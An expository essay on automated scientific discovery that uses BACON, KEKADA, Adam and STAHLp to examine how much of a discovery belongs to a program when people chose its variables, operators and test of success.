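# How much autonomy an AI shows when it searches a space that people built

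## What a search space is and who builds it

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to find laws, concepts or structures in data or mathematics. An early project, DENDRAL, began in 1965 and inferred the structure of organic molecules from their mass spectrograms. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM built up concepts of number theory, including prime numbers, from elementary notions such as sets and lists. In the same decade Pat Langley, at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote BACON, which extracted laws of physics from tables of numbers. Its best-known results were rediscoveries of laws its builders already knew. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) credits newer systems, such as the deep-learning model that found the antibiotic candidate halicin in a screen of chemical compounds, with real, checkable novelty.

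The same review adds that such systems depend on a person to formulate the problem and supply an efficient way to check answers. For about as long as these programs have existed, people have argued about how much of a discovery belongs to the program if people chose the variables, the language and the test of success. The argument is hard to follow without knowing roughly what these programs do at each step, and BACON is simple enough to work through by hand.

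### The parts of a search

*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) defines the task of programs like BACON as finding one or more general laws that summarise a given set of observations. The crudest method is generate-and-test, which *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes as one process producing candidate answers while another checks each candidate against the criteria for a solution. This method can in principle be applied to any problem, but it rarely succeeds if the generator proposes candidates blindly. Heuristic search instead modifies candidates the program has already tried, using the results so far to choose the next modification.

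The search space is the set of candidate answers that a program can express and try. The representation is the variables, concepts and language used to express the data and the candidate answers. An operator is a rule that turns one candidate into another, for instance by multiplying two quantities. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which candidate to try next, and the evaluator is the test or score used to decide which candidates count as good.

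The representation and the operators together determine the search space. If no sequence of operators can build a formula from the starting terms, the program will never produce that formula. Heuristics determine which parts of the space the program visits and in what order, so a poor heuristic can make the program miss a good answer that the space contains.

The vocabulary also fits programs that handle no measurements, such as AM. Its representation started from about 100 basic concepts, and its operators made new concepts by specialising, generalising or combining old ones. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982) report in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* that about 250 heuristics directed the work. The evaluator measured how interesting each task was, and tasks proposed by several heuristics tended to rank above those proposed by only one.

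### BACON.1 and Kepler's third law

Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619. It relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time the planet takes to complete one orbit, P. The ratio D³/P² is the same for every planet.

BACON is really a series of programs, and BACON.1 is the simplest of them. It consists of condition-action rules: when the data show a certain pattern, the program takes a certain step. Langley and Zytkow give three rules for relating two quantities:

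- If the two quantities rise together, define their ratio and look at its values.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product and look at its values.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has this value.

Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program in a modern programming language. They illustrate it with the three made-up planets the original team used. The first two columns below are the input, and the program computes the rest.

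| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

From planet A to planet C, D and P rise together, so the program computes their ratio, D/P, which has values 1, 0.5 and 0.333. D/P falls while D rises, so the program multiplies the two and obtains D²/P, with values 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and obtains D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. The rule for constants then applies, and the program returns Kepler's third law.

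BACON treats a quantity it has defined exactly like one in the original table, so a ratio can become part of a product, and that product can become part of another. Squares and cubes build up this way, although none of the rules refers to them. Langley and Zytkow attribute much of the program's power to this reuse of defined quantities. The rules also work outside astronomy. Given idealised distances and times for a falling object, they lead from D/T to D/T², which stays close to 9.8, and that is a form of Galileo's law of falling bodies.

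In Miller and Banerjee's version, a counter limits the size of the search space by capping how complicated a term may become. At the lowest setting that still allows Kepler's law, the program can reach ten relations between D and P. One setting lower, it cannot reach D³/P², however long it runs. Their version also takes a small detour through D²/P² because it compares the columns in a different order, but it ends at the same law.

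### What people gave the program

Before the run, people gave BACON.1 the two relevant columns, clean numbers, a set of arithmetic operators and the goal of finding a constant. Each of these contributed to the result, although nobody helped during the run.

People first choose the columns of the data table, which are the variables the program will work with. Kepler had no table of distance (D) and period (P). *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out that he had lists of planetary positions as seen from the Earth at different times, and had to guess that distance and period were the right variables. BACON.1 started with those variables already chosen. Later versions needed somewhat less guidance. Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported a program that could discover and ignore irrelevant variables, so a user could safely include columns that the law does not need.

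BACON.4 could also add a variable that the user had not supplied. Given data from experiments that mixed substances identified only by name, such as water, mercury and ethyl alcohol, it assigned each substance a number so that a single law fit the final temperatures. With water at 1.0, mercury came out at 0.0332 and ethyl alcohol at 0.456. These numbers are the specific heats, a property that the Scottish chemist Joseph Black introduced in the eighteenth century. The user still listed the initial variables and suggested values for them.

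The BACON team acknowledged that the figures for the three planets "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly", a remark Heeffer quotes in his critique of the program in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. Real measurements fit less exactly. The University of Auckland's lecture slides on BACON, *Discovering Qualitative and Quantitative Laws*, apply the same steps, from D/P to D³/P², to four moons of Jupiter and get 58.15, 51.06, 53.61 and 53.89. The largest value is about 7 percent above the mean. Miller and Banerjee's program treats a column as constant when every value falls within a chosen fraction of the mean, so these moons obey Kepler's law with a tolerance of 10 percent but not with one of 5 percent. The program can also loosen its own tolerance whenever it finds nothing. Miller and Banerjee note that with this feature it will inevitably find some relationship in every set of data,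 so somebody has to judge whether the relationship means anything.

The operators matter just as much, and the three planets happen to show why. Heeffer observes that they also satisfy a quadratic formula:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

For D = 1, 4 and 9 this gives exactly P = 1, 8 and 27. BACON.1 could not have found it, because products and ratios of D and P never produce a formula of this form. A later version, BACON.5, had different operators. It computed how fast one quantity changes relative to another, then how fast that rate changes, and so on until it reached a constant. Langley and colleagues show it recovering y = 3x² + 2x + 1 this way from five pairs of numbers. Heeffer's quadratic is therefore in BACON.5's search space but not in BACON.1's. A fourth planet at D = 16 would distinguish the two laws, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. Both laws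 fit the first three planets, so with only those data, the law a program finds depends on the operators people gave it.

Finally, the builders set the goal. BACON.1 stops when it finds a constant because its builders decided that a law takes the form of a constant. This was a sensible decision, since a great many physical laws take this form. The earliest version worked in an even more closed setting. In *BACON* (1977), Langley described an artificial two-dimensional universe in which the programmer specified the basic attributes of objects, such as position, colour and velocity, and wrote the laws by which they changed. The program succeeded when it combined all the attributes in the programmer's law into one quantity and found that its value was constant. Langley listed as one limitation that the program had special knowledge of which dimensions (time and objects) were worth generalising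 over.

Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), of the BACON team, say in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they focus mainly on how to get from given data to laws. They add that producing data and inventing instruments are also important parts of discovery.

### Five decisions

The list of things that people gave BACON.1 suits BACON.1. Other programs receive different things, and comparing them takes a more general list. Somebody or something has to make each of these decisions before a search can yield a discovery that others hear about:

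- The area, meaning the part of the world or of mathematics to work on. In the Kepler example this was the motion of the planets.
- The question. Here it was whether some fixed relation connects a planet's distance with its period.
- The representation, which was two columns of numbers, with products and ratios as the language for laws.
- The evaluator, which was constancy within a tolerance.
- The outputs to show, out of everything that the program returned over all its runs.

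Framing here means choosing a search's area, question, representation and evaluator before the search starts. Problem formulation is the part of framing that turns a broad area into a definite question with a way to recognise an answer. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed* (2025) reports a similar account by the researchers Battleday and Gershman, who say that formulating a scientific problem means specifying both the relevant phenomena and the properties that a theory of them must have.

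The choice of outputs is easy to overlook because it happens after the search. Miller and Banerjee's tests show how much it can affect the results. Following Langley's practice, they count a law as found if at least one combination of the program's settings leads to it. For PySR, a modern equation-finding program used for comparison, they count a success if the correct form appears anywhere in its list of candidate equations. Both rules are reasonable for testing whether a method can reach a known law, but they require a person who already knows the law to identify it. A scientist facing an unsolved problem would have the whole list and no one who could identify the right equation. Interpreting the output also requires prior knowledge. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, notes that BACON.4 found numbers in chemical data, but only people who already knew atomic theory could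 read them as atomic and molecular weights.

A program has autonomy over a decision to the extent that its own processing, rather than a person, settles it. A program can have autonomy over one decision without having it over others. When BACON.4 introduced specific heat, it gained some control over the representation, but its control over the area, the question and the evaluator did not change. In SAGA, the system in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), an inner loop improves a population of candidate designs against scoring functions, and an outer loop changes the objectives that those functions measure. The outer loop gives SAGA a good deal of control over its evaluator, and without it SAGA is an ordinary optimiser. The user still writes the overall goal, which should name the class of things to design, the properties they should have and any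 constraints that every candidate must meet.

A program that runs for a long time without human help has not necessarily chosen what to do. BACON.4 worked through a fixed grid of experiments that followed mechanically from the variables and values the user had given it. Its successor FAHRENHEIT, which Jan Zytkow wrote, picked some of its own measurements. After finding a law, it changed one variable in steps that doubled each time, until the law failed or the measuring instrument reached its limit. If the law failed, it then located the boundary by repeated halving. For one mixture of mercury and water, with the water at 30 degrees, it found that a simple linear law holds when the mercury starts between −18 and 142 degrees. FAHRENHEIT needed less supervision than BACON, but its users still decided its purpose, the variables to study, the first step, and the required precision.

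Modern laboratory robots can work unattended for much longer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a mobile robotic chemist that ran 688 experiments over eight days and improved a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction, sixfold. It also reports that several reviews judged such systems useful but still tied to a stated objective, purpose-built apparatus and a narrow search space. A run of Miller and Banerjee's BACON.1 takes about 0.03 seconds, also without intervention. Eight days of independent work is a far greater engineering achievement and saves people far more labour, but people chose the aim in both cases.

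Conversely, a program might propose a question no one had thought to ask but need people to carry out every experiment. It would run unattended for almost no time, yet it would have made the decision that the robotic chemist did not. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) describes proposing such questions as problem finding, as opposed to problem solving, and says that experienced researchers often find AI falls short at it.

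### The dispute

Herbert Simon, Langley and Bradshaw argued that scientific discovery consists of ordinary problem solving. On this view, framing a problem is another search, which a program could in principle also carry out. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, object that programs like BACON start from representations that people have coded by hand. On this second view, whoever turns a confused situation into a neat problem has already done the decisive part of the discovery. A third view treats autonomy as something that people and programs share, in amounts that can be measured decision by decision. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) is close to this view, since it lists BACON among its examples of "(partially) autonomous discovery".

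## The view that discovery is search and framing is more search

Simon's position began as a claim about people. Many philosophers of science, including Karl Popper, held that there are rational ways to test a theory but none to arrive at one. Downes's *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* describes Simon as an early advocate of the view that discovery is rational too. Bridewell and Langley's *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (2010) recalls that until the late twentieth century most academics thought discovery needed a "divine spark" that only humans had. It credits BACON and its successors with replacing that spark with something people can understand and program.

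### The argument

Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, gives the argument in its plainest form. It has four steps:

1. Scientists do many kinds of work. They formulate problems, look for interesting phenomena, find laws in data, invent representations, design experiments and build instruments.
2. In all of this they appear to use the same processes as people who choose chess moves, diagnose illnesses or solve laboratory puzzles.
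3. Those processes are selective search through a space of candidates, together with recognition, in which a familiar cue brings relevant knowledge to mind. What people call insight is recognition.
4. Formulating a problem and inventing a representation are among the tasks in step 1. They are therefore searches as well, each with its own space, its own operators and its own tests.

If this is right, science needs no separate theory of discovery, and a program could in principle do any part of it.

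Most of the evidence for step 2 comes from historical records and from programs that reach the historical result from what Simon considers the same starting point. Such a program proves that certain processes are enough to make the discovery, but not that the discoverer used them. Heeffer, who accepts that discovery is problem solving, uses chess as an example. Programs beat the world champion by looking up to twenty half-moves ahead, which chess masters do not do. This is a serious objection to BACON as an account of how people make discoveries. It matters less to the question of credit, since a program could make a discovery by a route that no person would take.

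Much of science also lacks the definite goal that a puzzle has. Simon and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, asking what Darwin was looking for beyond some way to order a confusing mass of facts. They answer in part that people break large problems into smaller ones, which can be ordinary. They also point to Lenat's program AM, whose only goal was to find interesting concepts and conjectures. AM repeatedly took the highest-rated task from its list, spent a fixed amount of computing on it, and rated the available tasks again. So a search can proceed with a vague goal if it has some measure of progress, and in AM's case Lenat wrote that measure.

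Simon and colleagues argue that scientists doing revolutionary work solve problems more as novices do than as experts do. In routine science, an expert in a well-understood field recognises the type of problem and applies a technique made for it. On new ground nobody has such a technique, so even a great scientist has to fall back on trial and error, guided by rules of thumb that work almost anywhere. If they are right, the discoveries that people admire most would depend on the general methods that are easiest to program.

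### Searching for a problem

Critics direct their attacks at Step 4, which Simon defends mainly with examples from his own career. He compares finding a problem to finding gold while picking wildflowers. The walker isn't looking for gold but has to notice it, and people notice what surprises them. Surprise requires expectations, which require knowledge. So one way to find a problem is to know a lot and be working on a different problem.

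In 1935 Simon was a student at the University of Chicago, studying how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. One part of the organisation maintained the grounds, another supplied the activity leaders, and they often argued over how to divide the money. The answer from economics was to divide it so that the next dollar brought the same return in either use. Simon saw no sign that anyone in Milwaukee thought this way, and he did not see how they could, because nobody had a common measure for better leaders and more attractive playgrounds. He began to ask how people decide when they cannot do the calculation that economic theory requires. Part of his eventual answer was that they settle for a solution that is good enough, which they can often find by heuristic search. He was still working on the question in 1987, because it kept leading him to smaller ones, including how scientists make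 discoveries.

Operators for a space of problems are easy to see in this story. A surprise turns one problem into another, and a broad problem breaks up into narrower ones. Simon's advice to young scientists in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery* supplies the tests. A problem is good if someone would care about the answer and the researcher has some idea of the first steps towards it. It is better still if the researcher has a "secret weapon", such as a new instrument or an observation that others have missed. A program could probably check its own methods to see whether it has a way to start on a problem. Checking whether someone would care about the answer is harder, because that depends on what other people want to know.

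The Milwaukee story is one man's memory of his own work half a century later, and he had a theory to defend, so it is better as an illustration of step 4 than as a test of it.

### Searching for a representation

Simon's case for representations starts from his work with Jill Larkin on diagrams. Two representations, such as a list of sentences about a triangle and a drawing of it, can contain the same information but differ greatly in how much work they take to use. Inventing a representation then becomes a search for a form in which the problem takes little work to solve, and a program can measure that work.

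One of Simon's own cases began with a 1947 paper by the economist Richard Goodwin. Economists often study one part of an economy in isolation, on the grounds that outside influences are weak. Simon wondered whether weak influences might add up over time. He pictured the economy as a large table of numbers, each giving the strength of one part's influence on another, and saw that he could reorder the rows and columns until the large numbers formed blocks along the diagonal. Later he pictured a building divided into rooms, and the rooms into cubicles, with every spot at a different temperature. Temperatures even out within each cubicle first, then within each room, and last across the building. He could therefore analyze each stage separately and simply, using averages for everything smaller. Simon and Albert Ando turned this idea into theorems and published them in 1961.

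In another case, about half of the different words in a book occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. These fractions fit the formula 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the number of occurrences, and Simon says he found it in much the way BACON would. To explain the formula, he imagined words moving from the group used once to the group used twice and so on, like water flowing down a cascade of pools. He later learned that G. Udny Yule, D. G. Champernowne and Benoit Mandelbrot had each published closely related ideas before him. Simon saw nothing magical in the steps he took, and the fact that four people took similar ones supports his view.

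But he could not say where the building or the cascade came from, and these two pictures are the changes of representation in the stories. He admitted that he had "not accounted at all for the cascade metaphor" and could not explain the source of the heat-exchange picture any further. Eight years later, the abstract of Simon (1995), *Machine discovery*, still described finding new representations and concepts as "relatively new domains" for research on discovery. For representations, step 4 was a research programme with little evidence to support it.

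### Students with Kepler's numbers

The view has experimental evidence for the step from data to law. Yulin Qin and Simon gave fourteen people the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, in unlabelled columns and without saying where the numbers came from. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports that four of the fourteen found Kepler's third law and a fifth came very close.

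Tape recordings of the sessions show that the subjects spent most of their effort trying one kind of function after another to see which fitted the numbers, and that their rules of thumb resembled BACON's. Qin and Simon found no sign of a special creative process in those who succeeded. They describe their subjects as people of ordinary intelligence, by which they mean enough to do well at a good university.

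The obvious objection is that the students, like BACON.1, received two columns that somebody else had chosen. According to Simon's later summary, the experimenters also asked them to find a function to fit the data, which told them that a function was worth looking for and how to recognise one. Their task was harder than Kepler's in one respect, because he knew that his numbers described planets and could use his beliefs about the heavens. Still, Qin and Simon's description of the conditions as "rather similar" to those of the original discoverer is generous. The experiment shows that many educated people can find the law within a laboratory session once the question, the representation and the evaluator are in place, which critics of BACON can accept.

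### KEKADA and the next question

Psychologists have long suspected that finding a problem differs from solving one. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes a study in which some artists treated their task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of the time finding and formulating a visual problem. The study doesn't settle whether problem finding is itself a search. Simon's best evidence that it can be is a program called KEKADA.

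In the 1980s, Deepak Kulkarni and Simon wrote KEKADA, a program that models the research of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who discovered in 1932 how the body makes urea. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) explains how the program turns a result into a question. Before each experiment, it sets an expected range for the outcome, based on the information it already has on similar substances. If the range for urea is 2 to 10 units and the experiment gives 20, the program counts the result as a surprise. It then makes the surprise its new topic and does not return to the old one.

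It has several strategies for studying a surprise. It tries to make the effect larger, tests whether related substances also show it, leaves out ingredients one at a time, and looks for a connection with other odd results. One run, on a problem that Krebs studied in 1933, went as follows:

- The user supplies the first surprise, which is that the amino acid ornithine produces ammonia in slices of kidney. KEKADA fails to enlarge the effect, so it tries other amino acids. When four of them produce ammonia, it makes amino acids in general its topic.
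- The program already holds three possible reactions by which amino acids could release ammonia. It tests the one that uses oxygen, choosing the amino acid alanine because alanine is reactive and cheap, and the results agree.
- While collecting more data it reaches glutamic acid, which yields less of the other product, a keto acid, than the program predicted. Glutamic acid becomes the topic.
- The program adds arsenite, which blocks certain reactions, and predicts that the amount of ammonia will stay the same. The amount rises, and this becomes the topic.
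- One hypothesis is that ammonia reacts with something else in the mixture. The program combines ammonia with glutamic acid and gets glutamine, a substance that had no known role in metabolism before Krebs's work.

The user chose the first of these topics and the program chose the later ones. It went from a question about ornithine to one about glutamic acid that nobody had given it, so it had some real autonomy over the choice of question, the second of the five decisions. The strategies were also fairly general. Of KEKADA's 43 heuristics, 28 are not specific to any field and none is specific to a particular problem. Kulkarni and Simon used the same program to rediscover the structure of ordinary alcohol and the production of electric current by magnetism.

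KEKADA relied on people for the rest. The user typed in the result of every experiment, and the builders supplied the chemistry behind its expectations and drew its strategies from records of how scientists had worked. More important for step 4, KEKADA cannot judge whether a question is worth asking. Every surprise, however trivial, replaces the current topic. Kulkarni and Simon call this counterintuitive and report that it works well on the problems they tried, but a scientist had already succeeded on those problems. They also say that the program as it stood would not make a good experimental scientist.

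### Exploring a space and transforming it

KEKADA changes its question, but it writes every question in the same language of substances, reactions and rates. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished two kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Both involve a conceptual space, which is the range of ideas that the rules of a given style of thinking allow. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules, while transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. BACON.1 explored the formulas that can be built from products and ratios. People made the changes that led to BACON.5, which could produce formulas that no run of BACON.1 could have produced.

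Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, argued in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006) that transforming a conceptual space, which Boden distinguishes from exploring one, is itself exploration of a space of spaces. Wiggins describes an exploring system with a universe of all possible concepts and three sets of rules. R determines which concepts belong to the conceptual space, T how the system moves from one concept to another, and E which concepts are valuable. Transforming the space means changing R or T. These rules are expressed in some language, and all the rule sets that the language can express form another universe, which a second system with its own three sets of rules can explore.

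For BACON the two levels would look like this:

| | Search for a law | Search for a way of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | All formulas in D and P | All sets of operators and heuristics that the rule language can express |
| R | Formulas built from products and ratios | Limits on which sets are allowable |
| T | The three rules for relating two quantities | A method for changing one set into another |
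| E | The value is constant within a tolerance | How well a program with that set finds laws |

The argument is logically sound, and it removes any difference of kind between exploring and transforming. It also moves the question of credit up a level, because somebody has to build the right-hand column. If people build it, they have framed the higher search just as they framed the lower one. Adding a third level to produce the second raises the same question about who built the third.

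A defender of Simon's view can partly answer that a general-purpose programming language can express any set of rules a computer can follow, so the builders need not restrict the higher universe at all. But that universe would then contain every possible program, and blind generation is hopeless in a space that large. The higher search needs good heuristics and, above all, a test that can recognise a better way of searching before it has produced any discoveries. Lenat tried something similar with EURISKO, a successor to AM that searched for new heuristics. Even King, a strong supporter of automated science, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that AM and EURISKO addressed a challenge that "remains unresolved", which is how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

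### Adam

In 1981 Simon and colleagues also conceded that BACON and AM had found nothing new to science, and that until some program did, critics could say the programmers had put the knowledge in. Ross King's robot Adam was an attempt to build a system that would make such a discovery. At the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, King had the idea of automating research, and in 2004 his team showed that a machine could do the separate steps of an investigation. By 2009 Adam was going through the whole cycle and obtaining new results.

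In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King describes Adam as an automated laboratory about the size of a small office cubicle, with a freezer, incubators, robotic arms and machines for handling liquids. It could start about 1,000 growth experiments a day. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew of many yeast enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions) whose genes they had not identified, and Adam's task was to find those genes.

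The team gave Adam a model of yeast metabolism written in logic. Each statement connected a gene with its enzyme, or an enzyme with the reaction it speeds up. From these statements, Adam could deduce what should happen to the yeast if a given gene were missing. One enzyme without a known gene was 2-aminoadipate transaminase. Adam looked for the same enzyme in other organisms and found that the gene Aadat encodes it in the brown rat. It then searched the yeast genome for genes that encode similar proteins, because similar proteins often share an ancestor and a function. It found three such genes and made each one a hypothesis.

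To test them, Adam took three yeast strains from its freezer, each lacking one of the genes, and grew them with chemicals involved in the reaction. It tracked their growth by measuring how much light passed through each culture. The differences were small, since biologists had already found the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, so Adam used machine learning to decide which differences were real. Adam also chose its experiments, using the probability of each hypothesis and the cost of the chemicals for each experiment to look for the series that would eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest expected cost.

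Adam confirmed 20 hypotheses about which genes encode which enzymes. King's team checked them against other sources and with manual experiments. Seven were already known, one appeared to be wrong and 12 were new to science. The checks supported Adam's hypotheses about all three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase. King suggests that biologists had missed these genes because all three encode the same enzyme, which hides the effect of losing any one of them. King calls the new knowledge modest but not trivial, which seems fair.

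Nobody on King's team knew the 12 answers beforehand, which counters the complaint that such programs only return what their builders know. The results don't address the complaint about framing, because the team made most of the choices. It chose yeast as the organism and always asked which gene encodes a given enzyme. It also wrote the logical language, supplied the strains, decided to generate candidates by similarity to known genes, and made growth the test. Adam chose only which genes to propose and which experiments to run, although by step 4 of Simon's argument a machine could make the other choices too.

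In an interview, Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King says that AI systems often generate ideas better than people do "in constrained spaces" but are not close to directing research. He expects later machines to do so because he thinks scientific ability forms a continuum from the average person to Newton and Einstein. If there is no sharp break along it, better computers, algorithms and data should carry machines past people, as they did in chess. The argument is persuasive for skills that current systems already have to some degree, but it assumes that the skill of choosing questions lies on the same continuum, which is the point in dispute.

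### The argument from parity

Supporters of the view also have a reply that does not depend on future machines, which is that human scientists do not frame their problems from nothing either. They inherit questions from teachers, instruments from engineers and concepts from their predecessors. If scientists still deserve credit for their discoveries, a program that relies on human framing should too.

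Simon's own career fits this view. He studied Milwaukee's playgrounds because they were relevant to his professor Jerry Kerwin's project, and he recognised the surprise because others had taught him economics. He says that any explanation of a discovery must take everything that came before it as starting conditions. In *Machine discovery* he adds that even a scientist working alone draws on knowledge and skills acquired from other people. Alan Turing had made a similar point about machines, that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover, and King repeats it in Adam's defence.

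Bridewell and Langley built a program that explains measurements over time by combining processes from a library, such as growth and predation in a model of rabbits and foxes. In one test it had to explain the water level in a Danish fjord from about a year of hourly measurements, using a partial model and 16 kinds of process that allowed more than 65,000 model structures. Programs of this kind sometimes ranked a scientifically absurd model above a sensible one because the absurd model fitted the data better. The remedy was to give the program further rules about which combinations make sense. Bridewell and Langley argue that scientists rely on the same kinds of knowledge when they build models, and mostly leave it unstated, which counts against the worry that such rules give the program the answer.

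Parity is a good argument against a double standard. Anyone who dismisses Adam because people gave it a question has to explain why Simon deserves credit for work that began with Kerwin's. But parity doesn't show that Adam and Simon contributed equally. Kerwin's project gave Simon a topic, while Adam's builders gave it the form of every question, the method for producing candidate answers and the test, which left Adam less to do. Turing's comparison also allows for unequal credit, since a teacher who leaves a pupil only the last line of a proof deserves most of the credit.

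People can also reject part of what they inherit. Kepler studied the bending of light in water and glass, using tables that went back almost unchanged to Ptolemy in the second century. For light passing from air into water, Ptolemy's angles of refraction rise from 8 degrees to 15.5, 22.5, 29 and so on, each step exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer attributes this regularity to the ancient astronomers' custom of filling in tables by arithmetic. The early version of BACON.5 looked for such constant differences, and Heeffer points out that it should have found a false quadratic law from these angles. Kepler never found the true law either, but he noticed the constant half degree in the medieval scholar Witelo's version of the table and concluded that Witelo had adjusted the measurements. Simon could reply that distrust of suspiciously regular data is one more heuristic,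 and a programmer could certainly add it to BACON, but the programmer would first have to see, as Kepler did, that the data warranted distrust.

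## The view that framing the problem is the discovery

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter base much of their case against BACON on the fact that people prepared its two columns of data. Those people already knew Kepler's law, so they could leave out Kepler's other data about the heavens and other ways of interpreting the data. Chalmers and colleagues call this hindsight, though they accept that it was inadvertent. Under these conditions, a program can look creative even if people did most of the creative work before it ran.

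They call the missing work high-level perception, or drawing meaning out of a situation. What people notice depends on their concepts and goals, and both change as the work goes on. An astronomer who thinks the Sun drives the planets has much better reason to compare their distances from it than one who puts the Earth at the centre.

Chalmers and colleagues argue that connecting BACON to a separate program that prepares its columns would not work, even in principle. The second program would need the search's goal and its results so far, so the two could not stay separate. This argument is about program design and doesn't rule out discovery by machines. Their own program, Copycat, solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" It revises its description of the letters while it looks for an answer, although its builders chose the alphabet as its world and gave it concepts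 such as "successor". Simon could accept most of this, because a search that changes its representation halfway through is still a search.

### How a program and a chemist arrived at oxygen

Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, knew that slowly heated lead turns into a powder that weighs more than the original metal. They called the powder a calx, and chemists now call it an oxide. The extra weight was hard to explain, because they believed that heating drives a flammable substance, phlogiston, out of the metal. Antoine Lavoisier eventually attributed the extra weight to a gas that the metal takes in from the air, and he named the gas oxygen.

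Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, compare his work with STAHLp, a program that Rose and Langley wrote in the 1980s. STAHLp starts from two beliefs:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston. This comes from the chemist Georg Ernst Stahl.
- Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. This comes from an observation by Joseph Priestley, who collected the gas in 1774.

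STAHLp puts Stahl's belief into Priestley's and derives that calx of mercury consists of itself, phlogiston and the gas. Cancelling the calx on both sides leaves phlogiston and the gas equal to nothing, which the program treats as an error. It traces the error back to the beliefs that caused it, lists the changes that would fix it, and picks the one that affects the fewest other beliefs. Here, that change adds the gas, oxygen, to the mercury side of Stahl's belief, so that mercury takes in oxygen when it becomes a calx.

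The gas was already in the input, so at most STAHLp discovered what it does. Even that depended on choices Lavoisier had to make for himself. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think air could combine with anything. They thought of substances as mixtures of earth, water and sometimes fire. Nobody could have expressed Priestley's belief in that scheme as a statement about what a calx contains, so Lavoisier first had to widen chemistry to include air.

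Lavoisier also had to decide that the total weight should be the same before and after a reaction. Chemists weighed the solids and liquids but did not routinely measure the air around them, so their totals seldom matched. Many saw nothing wrong with this because they believed that some substances, including diamond, could dissipate into nothing. They would not have seen a mistake in the result that STAHLp treats as an error. Lavoisier compared the total weight before and after a reaction, using the density of air to convert changes in its volume into changes in weight.

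Rose and Langley then chose two statements from a large and inconsistent body of chemical knowledge. Chemists of the time also knew that mercury gives off coloured fumes when nitrous acid touches it, and much of the evidence on whether metals other than lead gain weight was inconclusive or negative. Battleday and Gershman suggest that STAHLp might have reached a different conclusion if its input had included such facts, though they don't base this on a run of the program.

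The comparison is convincing evidence that STAHLp started late, but weaker evidence that Lavoisier's earlier work was a different kind of activity. On Battleday and Gershman's own account, he went from one discrepancy to the next. Results that did not fit led him to conclude that there are several kinds of air with different densities, and he developed equipment to measure them. He then found that calx of mercury gives off one kind of air when heated with charcoal and another, oxygen, when heated without it. KEKADA follows up surprises in roughly this way, though deciding whether a gas counts as a chemical was never part of its task.

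### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman use such cases to distinguish what they call the easy problem from the hard problem. In the easy problem, a scientist specifies an input, an output and a way to score the output, collects a large set of examples, and runs an optimisation program. Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence is an easy problem in this sense, although solving it took a great deal of engineering. The hard problem is coming up with such a problem in the first place.

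On this view, scientists divide the hard problem into two parts. Domain specification means deciding which phenomena a theory has to explain. Constraint specification means deciding what the theory must satisfy, given what people already know about the subject and in general. After that, finding a theory is an easy problem. For most AI systems, people specify both parts once, before the run.

Human scientists seldom frame a problem correctly at the first attempt. James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of the electromagnetic field, began with only part of what people knew about electricity: Michael Faraday's observations of induced currents and lines of magnetic force. He pictured magnetism as a medium full of spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. The particles turned out to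 be a good model of electric current, so he could bring currents into the theory. He later added static electricity and the polarisation of light. Each change to the model altered the range of phenomena he was trying to explain, which led him to change the model again.

A modern equation finder starts with much of the problem already framed. AI Feynman, a program published in 2020, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a table that listed the force between two objects alongside their masses, positions and the gravitational constant. Newton had to suppose that such a constant existed and that nothing else, including any medium between the objects, affected the force.

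Battleday and Gershman think a better pattern finder would not close the gap by itself, because somebody would still have to tell it which patterns are worth finding. A good supervisor teaches students which problems matter and which explanations count, and they think an AI scientist would need the same education in taste. They concluded that people were the only intelligent systems able to solve the hard problem, but they wrote in 2024, before the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026.

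### Csikszentmihalyi and Simon

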